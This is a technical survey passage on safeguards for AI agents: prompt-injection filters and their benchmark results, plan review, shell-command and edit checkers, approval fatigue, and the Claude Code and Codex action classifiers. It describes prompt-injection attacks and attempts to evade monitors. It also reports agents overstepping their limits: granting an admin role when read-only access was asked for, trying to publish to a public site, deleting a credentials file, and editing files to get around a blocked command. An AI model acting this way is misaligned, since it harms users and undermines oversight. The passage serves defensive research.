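Here λT is 5/50, or 0.1, so just under 5% of reads are stale. Renewing the copy daily lowers that to about 1%. A developer can set the limit based on how often the data changes and how much harm a stale read would do, and have the harness fetch a new copy when the old one expires.

The agent fetched the help page during the run, so its copy matched the live page, but the page itself was out of date. Fetching it again would not have helped the shop. An age limit on pages would flag many old ones that are still correct. The shop would do better to give each policy start and end dates and have the screen block any page whose policy has ended.

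The harness can also record the source of each stored fact, along with the time and the version of the page it came from. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes between runs, and one says "damaged goods: 60 days". If the shop deletes the old page, the note remains and will mislead the agent on later runs. If the source was recorded, the shop can find every note taken from that page and every refund that relied on those notes. This makes a false fact much easier to remove, though the record doesn't show whether a fact is true.

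### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. The usual screen is a small classifier that scores each tool result before the agent reads it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness discards the result or stops the run. Other screens remove the suspicious passage from the result or, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, add a warning.

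Stripping instructions from data can damage the data. In an example from *SecFid*, a user wants product reviews translated into Spanish, and one contains an instruction to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. The agent should translate that instruction like any other sentence. A screen that deletes it stops the attack but leaves the user with an incomplete translation.

Many of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office systems, with attacks hidden in the tool results. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used it in *Indirect Prompt Injections* to compare several defences for an agent built on GPT-4o. Their "Sanitizer" is a language model that sees the user's task and removes suspicious instructions from each tool result. Their "Minimizer" strips the agent's outgoing calls of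 any data the task doesn't require.

| Defence | Tasks solved without an attack | Tasks solved under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Classifier on tool results | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Sanitizer on tool results | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Minimizer on outgoing calls | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer and Minimizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

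The classifier stopped most attacks but halved the number of tasks the agent could finish when nobody was attacking it. The Sanitizer did better on both, though Bhagwatkar and colleagues regard its perfect score partly as evidence that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the Sanitizer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 69% to 16%. Adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer did not improve security on AgentDojo and lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished by another 16 percentage points.

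*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that combines an input filter with a check on the agent's behaviour. The filter, PromptGuard 2, classifies text from users and tools. The behaviour check, AlignmentCheck, uses a much larger model to compare the agent's reasoning and tool calls with the user's original objective, and stops the run if they diverge.

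Daniel Vaughan's *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) gives the results for each part on AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with no defence, 7.5% with the filter alone, 2.9% with the behaviour check alone and 1.75% with the combined system. The combined system also reduced the share of tasks solved from 47.7% to 42.7%. If the filter and the behaviour check missed attacks independently, about 1.2% would get past both. The measured 1.75% is not much higher, so the two seem to miss few of the same attacks. The behaviour check stopped more attacks than the filter, but it runs a large model over the agent's reasoning, whereas the filter is small and fast.

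### Newer tests of input filters

A filter's score on one set of attacks does not reliably predict its score on another. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's own data at a false-positive rate of 1%. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested it and 14 other detectors on tool results from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. At the same false-positive rate, the larger version of PromptGuard 2 caught 69.4% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 57.9% on τ-bench. The best detector, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench. Another, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, an older benchmark, but 2.1% on AgentDojo.

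Liu attributes PIGuard's result to its training data, which included 1,116 full examples from BIPIA. That data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard detected those 53 inside tool results no better than the nine that were absent from its training data. Horizon-Labs was trained on none of the benchmarks' attacks, but its training examples looked like tool results. A developer should therefore test a detector on results from the agent's own tools. Detection rates fall further when attackers adapt to a fixed filter, so Liu treats all these rates as upper bounds.

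Liu measured false alarms by replaying the correct tool calls for every AgentDojo task with no attacker present. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message that read "Password updated." Another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool results. Tasks produced 3.5 results on average, so this was enough to interrupt 69.1% of them. Longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. If false alarms are independent, even a 1% false-positive rate would give a run with 100 tool results a 63% chance of at least one.

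Filters also have less to prevent when the model already resists attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), fewer than 10% of the standard attacks succeeded against an undefended agent built on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Adding the PIGuard filter reduced that to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of 720 attack attempts that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded without its safeguards. If each model faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is about two successes, too few to show how much the safeguards added. Other current models are more vulnerable. In the same test, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running with full access.

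An average can also hide attacks that a filter misses every time. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) ran three AgentDojo banking tasks with and without the PromptGuard filter from LlamaFirewall. The planted text reached the agent in four of the six attacked runs, and in all four the agent sent money to the attacker, whether or not the filter was on. The sample is tiny, but running the same filter twice on the same text is no substitute for a different kind of check.

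### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 documents, 10 of which contain planted instructions. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will catch 9 or 10 of the malicious documents. It will also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

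Whether 1,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what the filter does with flagged documents. If it blocks them all, the agents lose 1,000 harmless ones, which might be acceptable if a single attack could empty a bank account. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, the review takes about 34 hours. Warning the agent takes almost no effort, but it leaves the decision to the model that an attack is meant to mislead.

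The company could also run a slower check on only the flagged documents. If that check has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the filter's, about 50 false alarms and 8 or 9 true alarms remain. Reviewing them all would take under two hours.

### Errors from sound input

Even a perfect input screen would miss the mistakes an agent makes with a clear task and accurate material. Anthropic describes a case from inside the company in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a cloud role with full administrative control. In another case, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A check on the agent's actions blocked both attempts.

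Both mistakes arose only when the agent decided what to do next. A better question at the start would not have prevented the first, because the request already included the words "read-only". In the second, the upload really had failed, and Claude's error was choosing a public site as the fallback.

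## Reviewing the plan before work starts

A written plan could have exposed the first of those two mistakes. If Claude had listed its steps for setting up billing access, a reviewer could have compared the administrator role in the plan with the request for read-only access. A plan for the upload would have looked fine, because Claude chose the public site only after the internal drive had failed. Plan review can't catch decisions that an agent makes later, when something unexpected happens.

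### What a plan contains

A plan can be a list of steps in ordinary language, but software can check more if the plan has more structure. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs each step with the tool that will carry it out and represents the plan as a graph, with arrows showing the order of the steps and the results they pass on. It also records what types of data each tool accepts and produces. For example, an arrow can go from a transcription tool to a translation tool because the first produces text and the second accepts it.

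A plan can also state what each step must return. In *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a step has a completion condition. For example, a step to find out who did something must return a person or an organisation.

### One faulty plan, three checks

Afoud and Wu had a small language model answer questions that depend on four linked facts. One question asked for the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The model's plan was, in slightly shortened form:

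1. Find the region where Esparza was born.
2. Find the navigator whose child has a name associated with that region.
3. Find who explored the east coast of the region from step 2.
4. Find the navigator named in step 3.

The check that takes the least compute uses ordinary code to apply structural rules. Afoud and Wu's program tested whether the plan was readable and of acceptable length, had no duplicate steps, used only tools that existed, gave each step a completion condition and ended in a proper final step. It also checked for steps that referred to themselves, to later steps or to steps that didn't exist. The plan passed, even though step 2 returns a person and step 3 treats the result as a region. A rule that compares the two types would catch this error without a model. Afoud and Wu propose such a rule but didn't build it for their pilot.

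A second check is to ask a model whether the steps would answer the question if they all succeeded. These steps wouldn't, because none identifies the continent and step 4 looks for an explorer, not an explorer's son. The pilot's plan judge rejected all five plans, usually because a plan didn't guarantee that one thing was the same as another. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, and the judge was supposed to assume that each step would succeed. A judge that rejects every plan catches all the bad ones, but its verdicts don't help distinguish them from good ones.

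The third check is a person's approval. Someone who compares the plan with the question line by line can see that the plan leaves out the continent and the son. Someone skimming the plan might miss these omissions because every line mentions something relevant, such as a navigator or a coast.

When the agent carried out the plan, step 1 correctly returned Guadalajara, step 2 returned the wrong navigator, and step 3 returned James Cook. The agent then kept searching until its budget ran out. Every result it found was of the right type and appeared in the source text, so all of them passed the checks on individual steps.

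### Criticism from a list of known errors

A model asked to criticise a plan may invent problems if it has no further guidance. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the reviewing model a list of errors that agents have made before. To compile it, they ran an agent three times on each question in a training set and kept the questions that produced both successes and failures. A language model compared the successful runs with the failed ones, described the planning errors and merged similar descriptions. After manual pruning, three types of error remained: failing to check an answer against every condition in the task, choosing an unsuitable tool, and verifying content too superficially.

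Before the agent acts, the reviewer compares its plan with the list and revises the plan if it finds a match. An agent that gets stuck can draw up a new plan, which goes through the same review.

Wang and colleagues tested PreFlect on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing and other tools. They compared it with Reflexion and Self-Refine, two methods in which an agent criticises its own work afterwards and tries again. With GPT-4.1, the agent solved 46.1% of the tasks without any of these methods, 49.7% with either Reflexion or Self-Refine, and 58.2% with PreFlect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it solved 50.3% without any of them, 52.7% with Reflexion and 59.4% with PreFlect. The advantage was smaller on 100 factual questions from another benchmark, SimpleQA. With GPT-4.1, the agent answered 83 correctly using PreFlect and 79 using Reflexion. With Gemini,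 it answered 81 correctly using either PreFlect or Self-Refine.

Much of the gain on GAIA depended on replanning during the run. Without it, the GPT-4.1 agent solved 51.5% of the tasks. That was only three more tasks than with the older methods, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the error list, the agent solved 50.3%.

One of the paper's examples shows why replanning matters. An agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed. After 14 fruitless steps, it planned to fetch the site's banner image from a web archive. The reviewer objected that the agent's page-reading tool could not retrieve images, so the revised plan was to read the archived page's source text. The agent then found the answer within a few steps. The reviewer could not have raised this objection before the first step, because the agent did not yet know that the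 site was gone.

The reviewer found fault with 74.4% of the updated plans, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many of those objections were correct. False alarms are fairly cheap when revision is automatic. The GPT-4.1 run on GAIA cost $54.48 with PreFlect and $46.31 without it, and the agent solved 20 more tasks with PreFlect, at about 41 cents for each extra success. Having a person examine three out of four plans would cost far more.

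### Which planning errors a checker can remove

A fluent plan can hide a mistake in how its steps connect. In an example from Hao and colleagues, a plan sends a poster to the tool meant for a chart and the chart to the tool meant for the poster. Both files are images, so the types match, and each step sounds reasonable on its own.

GNNVerifier checks plans for such mistakes with a graph neural network, a model that processes items and the links between them. Hao and colleagues trained it on correct plans and on copies damaged by swapping tools, deleting steps or merging steps. The network scores the plan as a whole and estimates the risk at each step and connection. If the overall score is too low, a language model can make up to three edits at the riskiest places, choosing from a shortlist of tools. The system keeps the edited plan only if its score improves.

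The table shows how many plans exactly matched a reference plan after different kinds of review. GPT-4o wrote each plan in one go, and each dataset had 500 test requests.

| Review | HuggingFace (AI tools) | Multimedia | DailyLife (everyday services) | UltraTool (mixed tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 49.6% | 72.8% | 36.8% |
| Model revises its own plan | 31.2% | 48.4% | 48.2% | 30.8% |
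| Model compares plan with request | 34.0% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 26.5% |
| Rules on which tools can connect | 34.8% | 51.6% | 72.8% | 42.4% |
| GNNVerifier | 43.8% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 42.8% |

Review by a language model usually made plans match the reference plans less closely. On DailyLife, the revised plans used almost the same tools as before but connected them differently. Some of those plans might still have worked, because the test does not execute plans and counts every departure from the reference as a failure. GNNVerifier also had the advantage of training on reference plans from the same datasets, so its lead may partly come from having learned how those plans are written.

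The rules did almost as well as GNNVerifier on UltraTool, but they help only when a plan breaks them. Hao and colleagues also tried GNN4Plan, a planner that builds plans from permitted connections. The rules changed nothing in its GPT-4o plans, but GNNVerifier improved some of them.

Hao and colleagues counted errors before and after GNNVerifier's corrections for three planners: the one-go method, GNN4Plan, and ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and adding steps.

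- *Missing steps* fell with all three planners.
- *Wrong tools* fell sharply in plans written in one go. On DailyLife, the count did not change with ReAct or GNN4Plan, though it was already low.
- *Impossible connections*, where a tool cannot accept the previous tool's output, fell in plans written in one go. GNN4Plan had none to begin with, and ReAct's count on DailyLife went from two to three.
- *Possible but wrong connections*, like the swapped images, fell with all three planners. A rule about data types cannot detect these.

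### People as plan reviewers

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people that tested whether human involvement improves an agent's plans and results. Participants handled six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. An agent built on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task and then turned each main step into one action. One group could edit the plans, another could approve or change the actions, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. Three of the six original plans were flawed.

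Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues called this trust calibrated if a participant trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted a worse one. No group's trust was calibrated more than 27% of the time for the three tasks with flawed plans, compared with 75% to 97% for the three with sound plans. Most people trusted the plan either way. The chance to edit it made no overall difference.

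Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 on a five-point scale to between 3.6 and 3.7. It helped with a currency task, where the original plan put two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one. No participant got a correct result with the original plan, compared with 10% and 13% in the two groups that could edit it. But in an alarm-setting task, where the plan was already correct, editing reduced the share of correct results from 95% to 75% among people who could not change the actions, and from 89% to 82% among those who could.

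Letting participants change the agent's actions helped most in the task involving a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not fit the request. At most 6% of results were correct when participants could not change the actions, compared with 22% or 23% when they could. Across all six tasks, the groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56% and did not differ significantly.

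Many tasks would have failed even with perfect plan review. Of 717 cases with a top-quality plan, 235 ended with a wrong result, nearly always because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Current agents should make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, but they also write more convincing plans, so misplaced trust may be harder to correct. The participants were crowdworkers offered a five-pence bonus for each good plan, and people spending their own money might read more carefully.

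The questions reviewers are asked can affect how much they overrely on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks before judging the resulting drafts. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. The assumptions question reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort, although participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. Asking about assumptions also suits agents' plans, since unverified assumptions were the most common cause of failure in Zhao and colleagues' command-line runs.

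### Rejected plans and rejected permissions

Claude Code users seem much more critical than He and colleagues' participants. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. It attributes the difference to people scrutinising plans more closely. Users can receive hundreds of permission requests a day, and in one experiment most people approved a dangerous command that Anthropic had planted among the requests.

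The gap could also arise without any extra scrutiny, because a plan bundles many decisions. Suppose a user objects to 3% of decisions wherever they appear, and rejects a plan if it contains at least one such decision. If objections are independent, the chance of rejecting a plan with 16 decisions is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

Real plans vary in length and their decisions are related, so this doesn't explain the actual figures. But it does mean the two percentages can't be compared as if they measured attention to the same amount of material.

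Users may reject a sound plan because they want a smaller change or have thought of a better idea, so a rejection is not always a caught error. The low rejection rate for permission requests is partly to be expected even from careful users, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were faulty or how many faulty plans users approved, so the 39% measures neither recall nor the false-positive rate. It does show that people often use plan approval to change what the agent is about to do, which they rarely do with permission requests.

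### Plans meet the world

The shop's refund plan could pass all three kinds of check. Its tools exist, its steps are in order, and they would achieve the goal if the order were eligible for a refund. A manager who relied on the old help page would approve it. The mistake is in the agent's information about the shop. Lookups rarely change anything, so an agent can do them before the review and attach the evidence to its plan. The reviewer can then check the sources as well as the steps.

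Approval also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow the plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it and validate the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs, and two DeepSeek models often wrote the test before looking at the code. All four models solved more issues with the standard plan than without a plan, and repeating the plan to the agent every five steps helped further.

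Liu and colleagues found that agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. Success fell when the researchers removed the reproduction step, even for models that usually ignored it. Part of the drop came from malformed tool calls, which DeepSeek-R1 produced on 349 issues under the shortened plan. Still, a reviewer who deletes a step that looks unnecessary may make the result worse, as some participants in He and colleagues' study did. The researchers supplied the plans in the coding study, and agents might follow their own plans more closely.

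Newer models can follow a plan's immediate priorities closely without doing better on the task. For *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which of two records the agent should read first. In retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna chose one record 90.9% of the time when the plan put it first and 0.3% of the time when the plan put the other first. But in 1,080 complete runs with three models, success rates with a plan ranged from 19.4 percentage points below to 8.3 points above those without one. The differences in retail and airline tasks were all compatible with no effect. Large gains were unlikely because either reading order was acceptable. A reviewer's time is better spent on payments and deletions than on the order of harmless lookups.

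When an agent replans, the approval of its old plan does not cover the new one. PreFlect reviews each new plan automatically. If a person approved the original plan, the harness would have to pause for approval again, at least when the new plan adds an action that is hard to undo.

In Afoud and Wu's pilot, planning made agents much worse when their answers went through automatic checks. Of these agents' runs, 12 of the 15 without a plan were correct, compared with 1 of the 12 that carried out a plan. The pilot had 47 runs in total on five questions, all with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The plan judge rejected every plan, which helped because the system then tackled each question without one and got four of the five right.

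Several features of the pilot put planning at a disadvantage. Four subtasks shared a budget of 12 steps, so each had three, just enough to search, read and answer. The small model wrote its own plans, and there was no working check of how the steps fitted together. The runs were also far from independent, since most repeats gave the same result as the first attempt.

The pilot's comparison of agents with and without checks has a different confound. Agents with no checks gave an answer in none of their ten scoreable runs, while agents with checks but no planner gave one in eight of ten. The checked agents also had loop controls, such as a block on repeating the same search, which may explain much of that difference. In exploratory runs with larger models, planning did help agents that had no other checks.

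## Checking each action before it takes effect

An agent's plan to tidy a folder may include "delete leftover files" without naming any, but the command that carries out the step has to name them, so an action check can use details that a plan reviewer never had. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a casual request to clean up a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish and two belonged to the project. Three of the four agents deleted the fifth, `.env.old`, which held the only copy of a live system's database address and access key.

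A checker that received the delete command before it ran could have saved the file. That checker could be a set of fixed rules, a person, or another model.

### Fixed rules for shell commands

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a rule-based checker for shell commands, the typed instructions with which agents run programs. It checks three things:

1. *Syntax.* The shell's own parser reads the command without running it. A missing quotation mark fails here.
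2. *Program.* The checker looks up whether the program exists on the machine.
3. *Options.* The checker compares each option, such as `--colour`, with a list it has extracted from the program's help text. If it could not extract a list, it lets the command through.

Althoubi determined which commands were valid before testing the checker on them. The 1,986 valid commands came from a collection of human-written examples. Althoubi then altered commands to produce four groups of 1,986 invalid ones, each group with a different error: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option or an invalid short option. The full set had 9,930 commands for 482 programs.

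The full checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands and raised no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from the options check, which rejected real options it failed to find in the help text.

These results depend heavily on the test's design. The two simpler checks caught half of the errors because two of the four groups contained the kinds of errors they detect. They were almost certain to catch all of those, since Althoubi had used the same parser and program lookup to confirm that the commands were invalid. The options check caught 91.6% of each of the other two groups, so the checker's recall would fall to about 92% for an agent that mostly gets options wrong. Althoubi also tested 42 commands from a real Claude model, but all of them were valid, so the study doesn't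 show how often agents make any of these errors.

When invalid commands are rare, a 10% false-positive rate means that most alarms will be false. Althoubi suggests that only the syntax and program checks should block a command, while the options check should just warn the agent. Ignoring one ambiguous type of option also cuts the false-positive rate to 7.0%. Recall did not fall in the test, but none of the invalid commands contained an error of that type, so the test could not have shown a drop.

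The checks typically take under three milliseconds per command and need no model. Even the two simpler checks can raise false alarms in ordinary use, because the program lookup doesn't recognise shortcuts that users have defined.

### Edits that land in the wrong place

An invalid command often produces an error message anyway, so catching it early may save the agent only a failed attempt. A misplaced edit can do damage without any message. Suppose the shop keeps its refund settings in a Python file, and the agent reads these lines:

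```
1  CURRENCY = "USD"
2  DAMAGED_DAYS = 60
3  UNOPENED_DAYS = 14
```

The agent has to shorten the window for damaged goods to 30 days. It asks the editing tool to replace line 2 with `DAMAGED_DAYS = 30`. Meanwhile a colleague has added a comment at the top of the file, which moved every other line down by one. The edit now produces this:

```
1  # Refund settings
2  DAMAGED_DAYS = 30
3  DAMAGED_DAYS = 60
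4  UNOPENED_DAYS = 14
```

The tool reports success, but the currency setting is gone, and the window is still 60 days because in Python a later assignment replaces an earlier one. The file is valid Python, so a syntax check would pass it. The first error will appear when another part of the program needs the currency.

The agent could instead have asked the tool to find `DAMAGED_DAYS = 60` and replace it with `DAMAGED_DAYS = 30`. The new comment would have made no difference. If the colleague had removed the spaces around the equals sign, the tool would have found no match and reported a failure, and the agent could have reread the file.

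Althoubi used 640 edits to 224 Python files to compare these ways of specifying where an edit goes. For each edit, Althoubi first decided what the finished file should contain, then wrote the edit in several formats, and then shifted lines or changed the indentation in the original file. Any edit that went through but did not produce the intended file counted as a silent failure. The table gives the results for files with shifted lines or changed indentation.

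| How the edit finds its place | Applied correctly | Misapplied silently |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| A diff, which quotes the surrounding lines | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Most similar text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

After files shifted by a single line, edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of them. Exact search-and-replace never silently misapplied an edit, but it rejected most edits because new indentation changed the text it had to match. Even in unchanged files, edits addressed by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time, because some files contained two functions with the same name.

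Exact matching is this safe only if the tool refuses an edit whose search text appears more than once. If the agent had searched for just `60`, and a line higher up set a timeout of 60 seconds, a tool that took the first match would have changed the timeout. Exact search-and-replace with a first-match rule silently misapplied 2.0% of edits.

Matching on similar text was much more dangerous when one edit changed several places, and it silently misapplied 39% of those edits. Althoubi's stricter version accepts a similar passage only if its similarity score is at least 0.90 and beats the next-best passage's by 0.20. This version failed silently once in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the single-place edits to files that had changed. Refusing about half of these edits is tolerable when the agent can reread the file and retry.

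The study includes only nine edits from a real model, all of them valid, so it doesn't show how often files change between reading and editing. An agent can cause such changes itself, since every line it adds renumbers all the lines below it.

### Valid commands that do harm

Althoubi's checker would let through `rm .env.old`, the command to delete the credentials file, because it has correct syntax, names a real program and contains no invalid option. Similarly, a safe editing tool would set the refund window to 300 days as reliably as to 30. Althoubi acknowledges that the checks establish whether an action can be carried out as written, not whether it is right.

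Rules can also encode policy, for example by forbidding any refund above $100. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a rule that denies an action applies no matter how much freedom the user has otherwise given the agent. Writing rules that prevent harm without blocking the work is hard. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks tool calls against strict formal rules. Across six test domains, the system stopped nearly all direct attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. On a set of retail tasks, the share fell less, from 86.9% to 75.0%. The rules were much less effective against attacks meant only to produce harmful text in the agent's reply, because those attacks involved no tool call.

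Users who write their own rules tend to make them too loose. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which amounts to allowing almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom allowed every command beginning with "python".

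### People who approve nearly everything

The person who gave the agent its task is well placed to judge whether an action is wise, and agents that pause for permission seem to overstep less. In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took unauthorised actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Three more permissive coding agents, including Claude Code, did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. The products also differ in other ways, so pausing may not explain the whole difference, and it only helps if the person reads the request before answering.

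People who are asked to approve an agent's actions often stop paying attention to what they approve after many requests. Developers call this *approval fatigue*. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, which may be a sign of approval fatigue but doesn't show how much danger they miss.

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment measured that directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

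Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester received only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. But Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed individual reviewers over time in *Habituation at the Gate* and found a similar drift in their reviews of agents' finished code.

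Anthropic was testing its own product, and several features of the experiment make the size of the gap uncertain. The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a dangerous command. They knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and this may have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this study, and a checker can catch more dangerous commands by refusing more commands overall.

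Adding a tired reviewer after the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who read the code can still miss a deleted file or a leaked password, because neither has to leave a trace in the code.

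Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers reported their own behavior and weren't a representative sample, but their answers suggest that warning people about the risks won't be enough to make them review actions closely.

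Even an attentive user cannot judge some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and traces 105 partly to problems with user review. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but its effect depends on what is in the script.

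A better prompt would show what the action will do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect the exact changes in code were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. The paper recommends that prompts state whether an action can be undone, so that people can focus on those that can't.

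### A model in place of the person

Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode to take over most of these approvals, and it is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review. Most other actions go to the classifier, which works in two stages. Anthropic instructs the first stage to answer yes or no without reasoning and to block when in doubt. The second stage reasons about whatever the first flags.

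The second stage lowers the false-positive rate on ordinary tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also clears some dangerous actions. The first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the real unauthorised actions in Anthropic's test, compared with 17% for the full system.

When the classifier blocks an action, it returns a reason, and the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. A false alarm therefore tends to result in one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

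In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to a forced update that overwrites the shared history. Anthropic says it could not fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions without losing more than it gained. It advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

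Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, lists unclear intent as one of the conditions in which the classifier may let a risky action through. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this soon after the launch with 128 prompts that made the purpose clear but left the target, reach or risk of the action vague. Agents working on these prompts took 253 actions that changed something. The classifier checked 160 of them and missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among them. The rest were edits inside the project folder, which bypass the classifier. With those included, 81.0% of the dangerous actions went through. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file, which unintentionally avoided the check.

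OpenAI's Codex has a similar arrangement, in which the agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and a second agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to the reviewing agent instead, which refused seven. The working agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

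| Checker | Test | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Planted, clearly dangerous commands | 89% | Not reported |
| Claude Code | Real unauthorised actions and ordinary calls | 83% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | Vague tasks, checked actions only | 29.7% | 31.9% |
| Codex | Synthetic unauthorised actions and requests that users had approved | 90.3% | 0.9% |

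The figures for Claude Code come from different versions, but the gap between the first and third rows is too wide for updates alone to explain. The classifier does well when the danger is obvious and much worse when the judgment depends on what the user meant. Codex's 0.9% is also uncertain, because the calculation treats every request that a user approved as harmless. Given how people approve requests, some of those refusals may have been correct.

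Deliberate attacks can get past both checkers. Apollo Research, a safety company, built attacks to evade Claude Code's classifier. The classifier missed a minority of them, and missed fewer after Anthropic strengthened it. OpenAI's testers found ways to trick Codex's reviewer into approving commands.

Anthropic has also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with sessions that used auto mode. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

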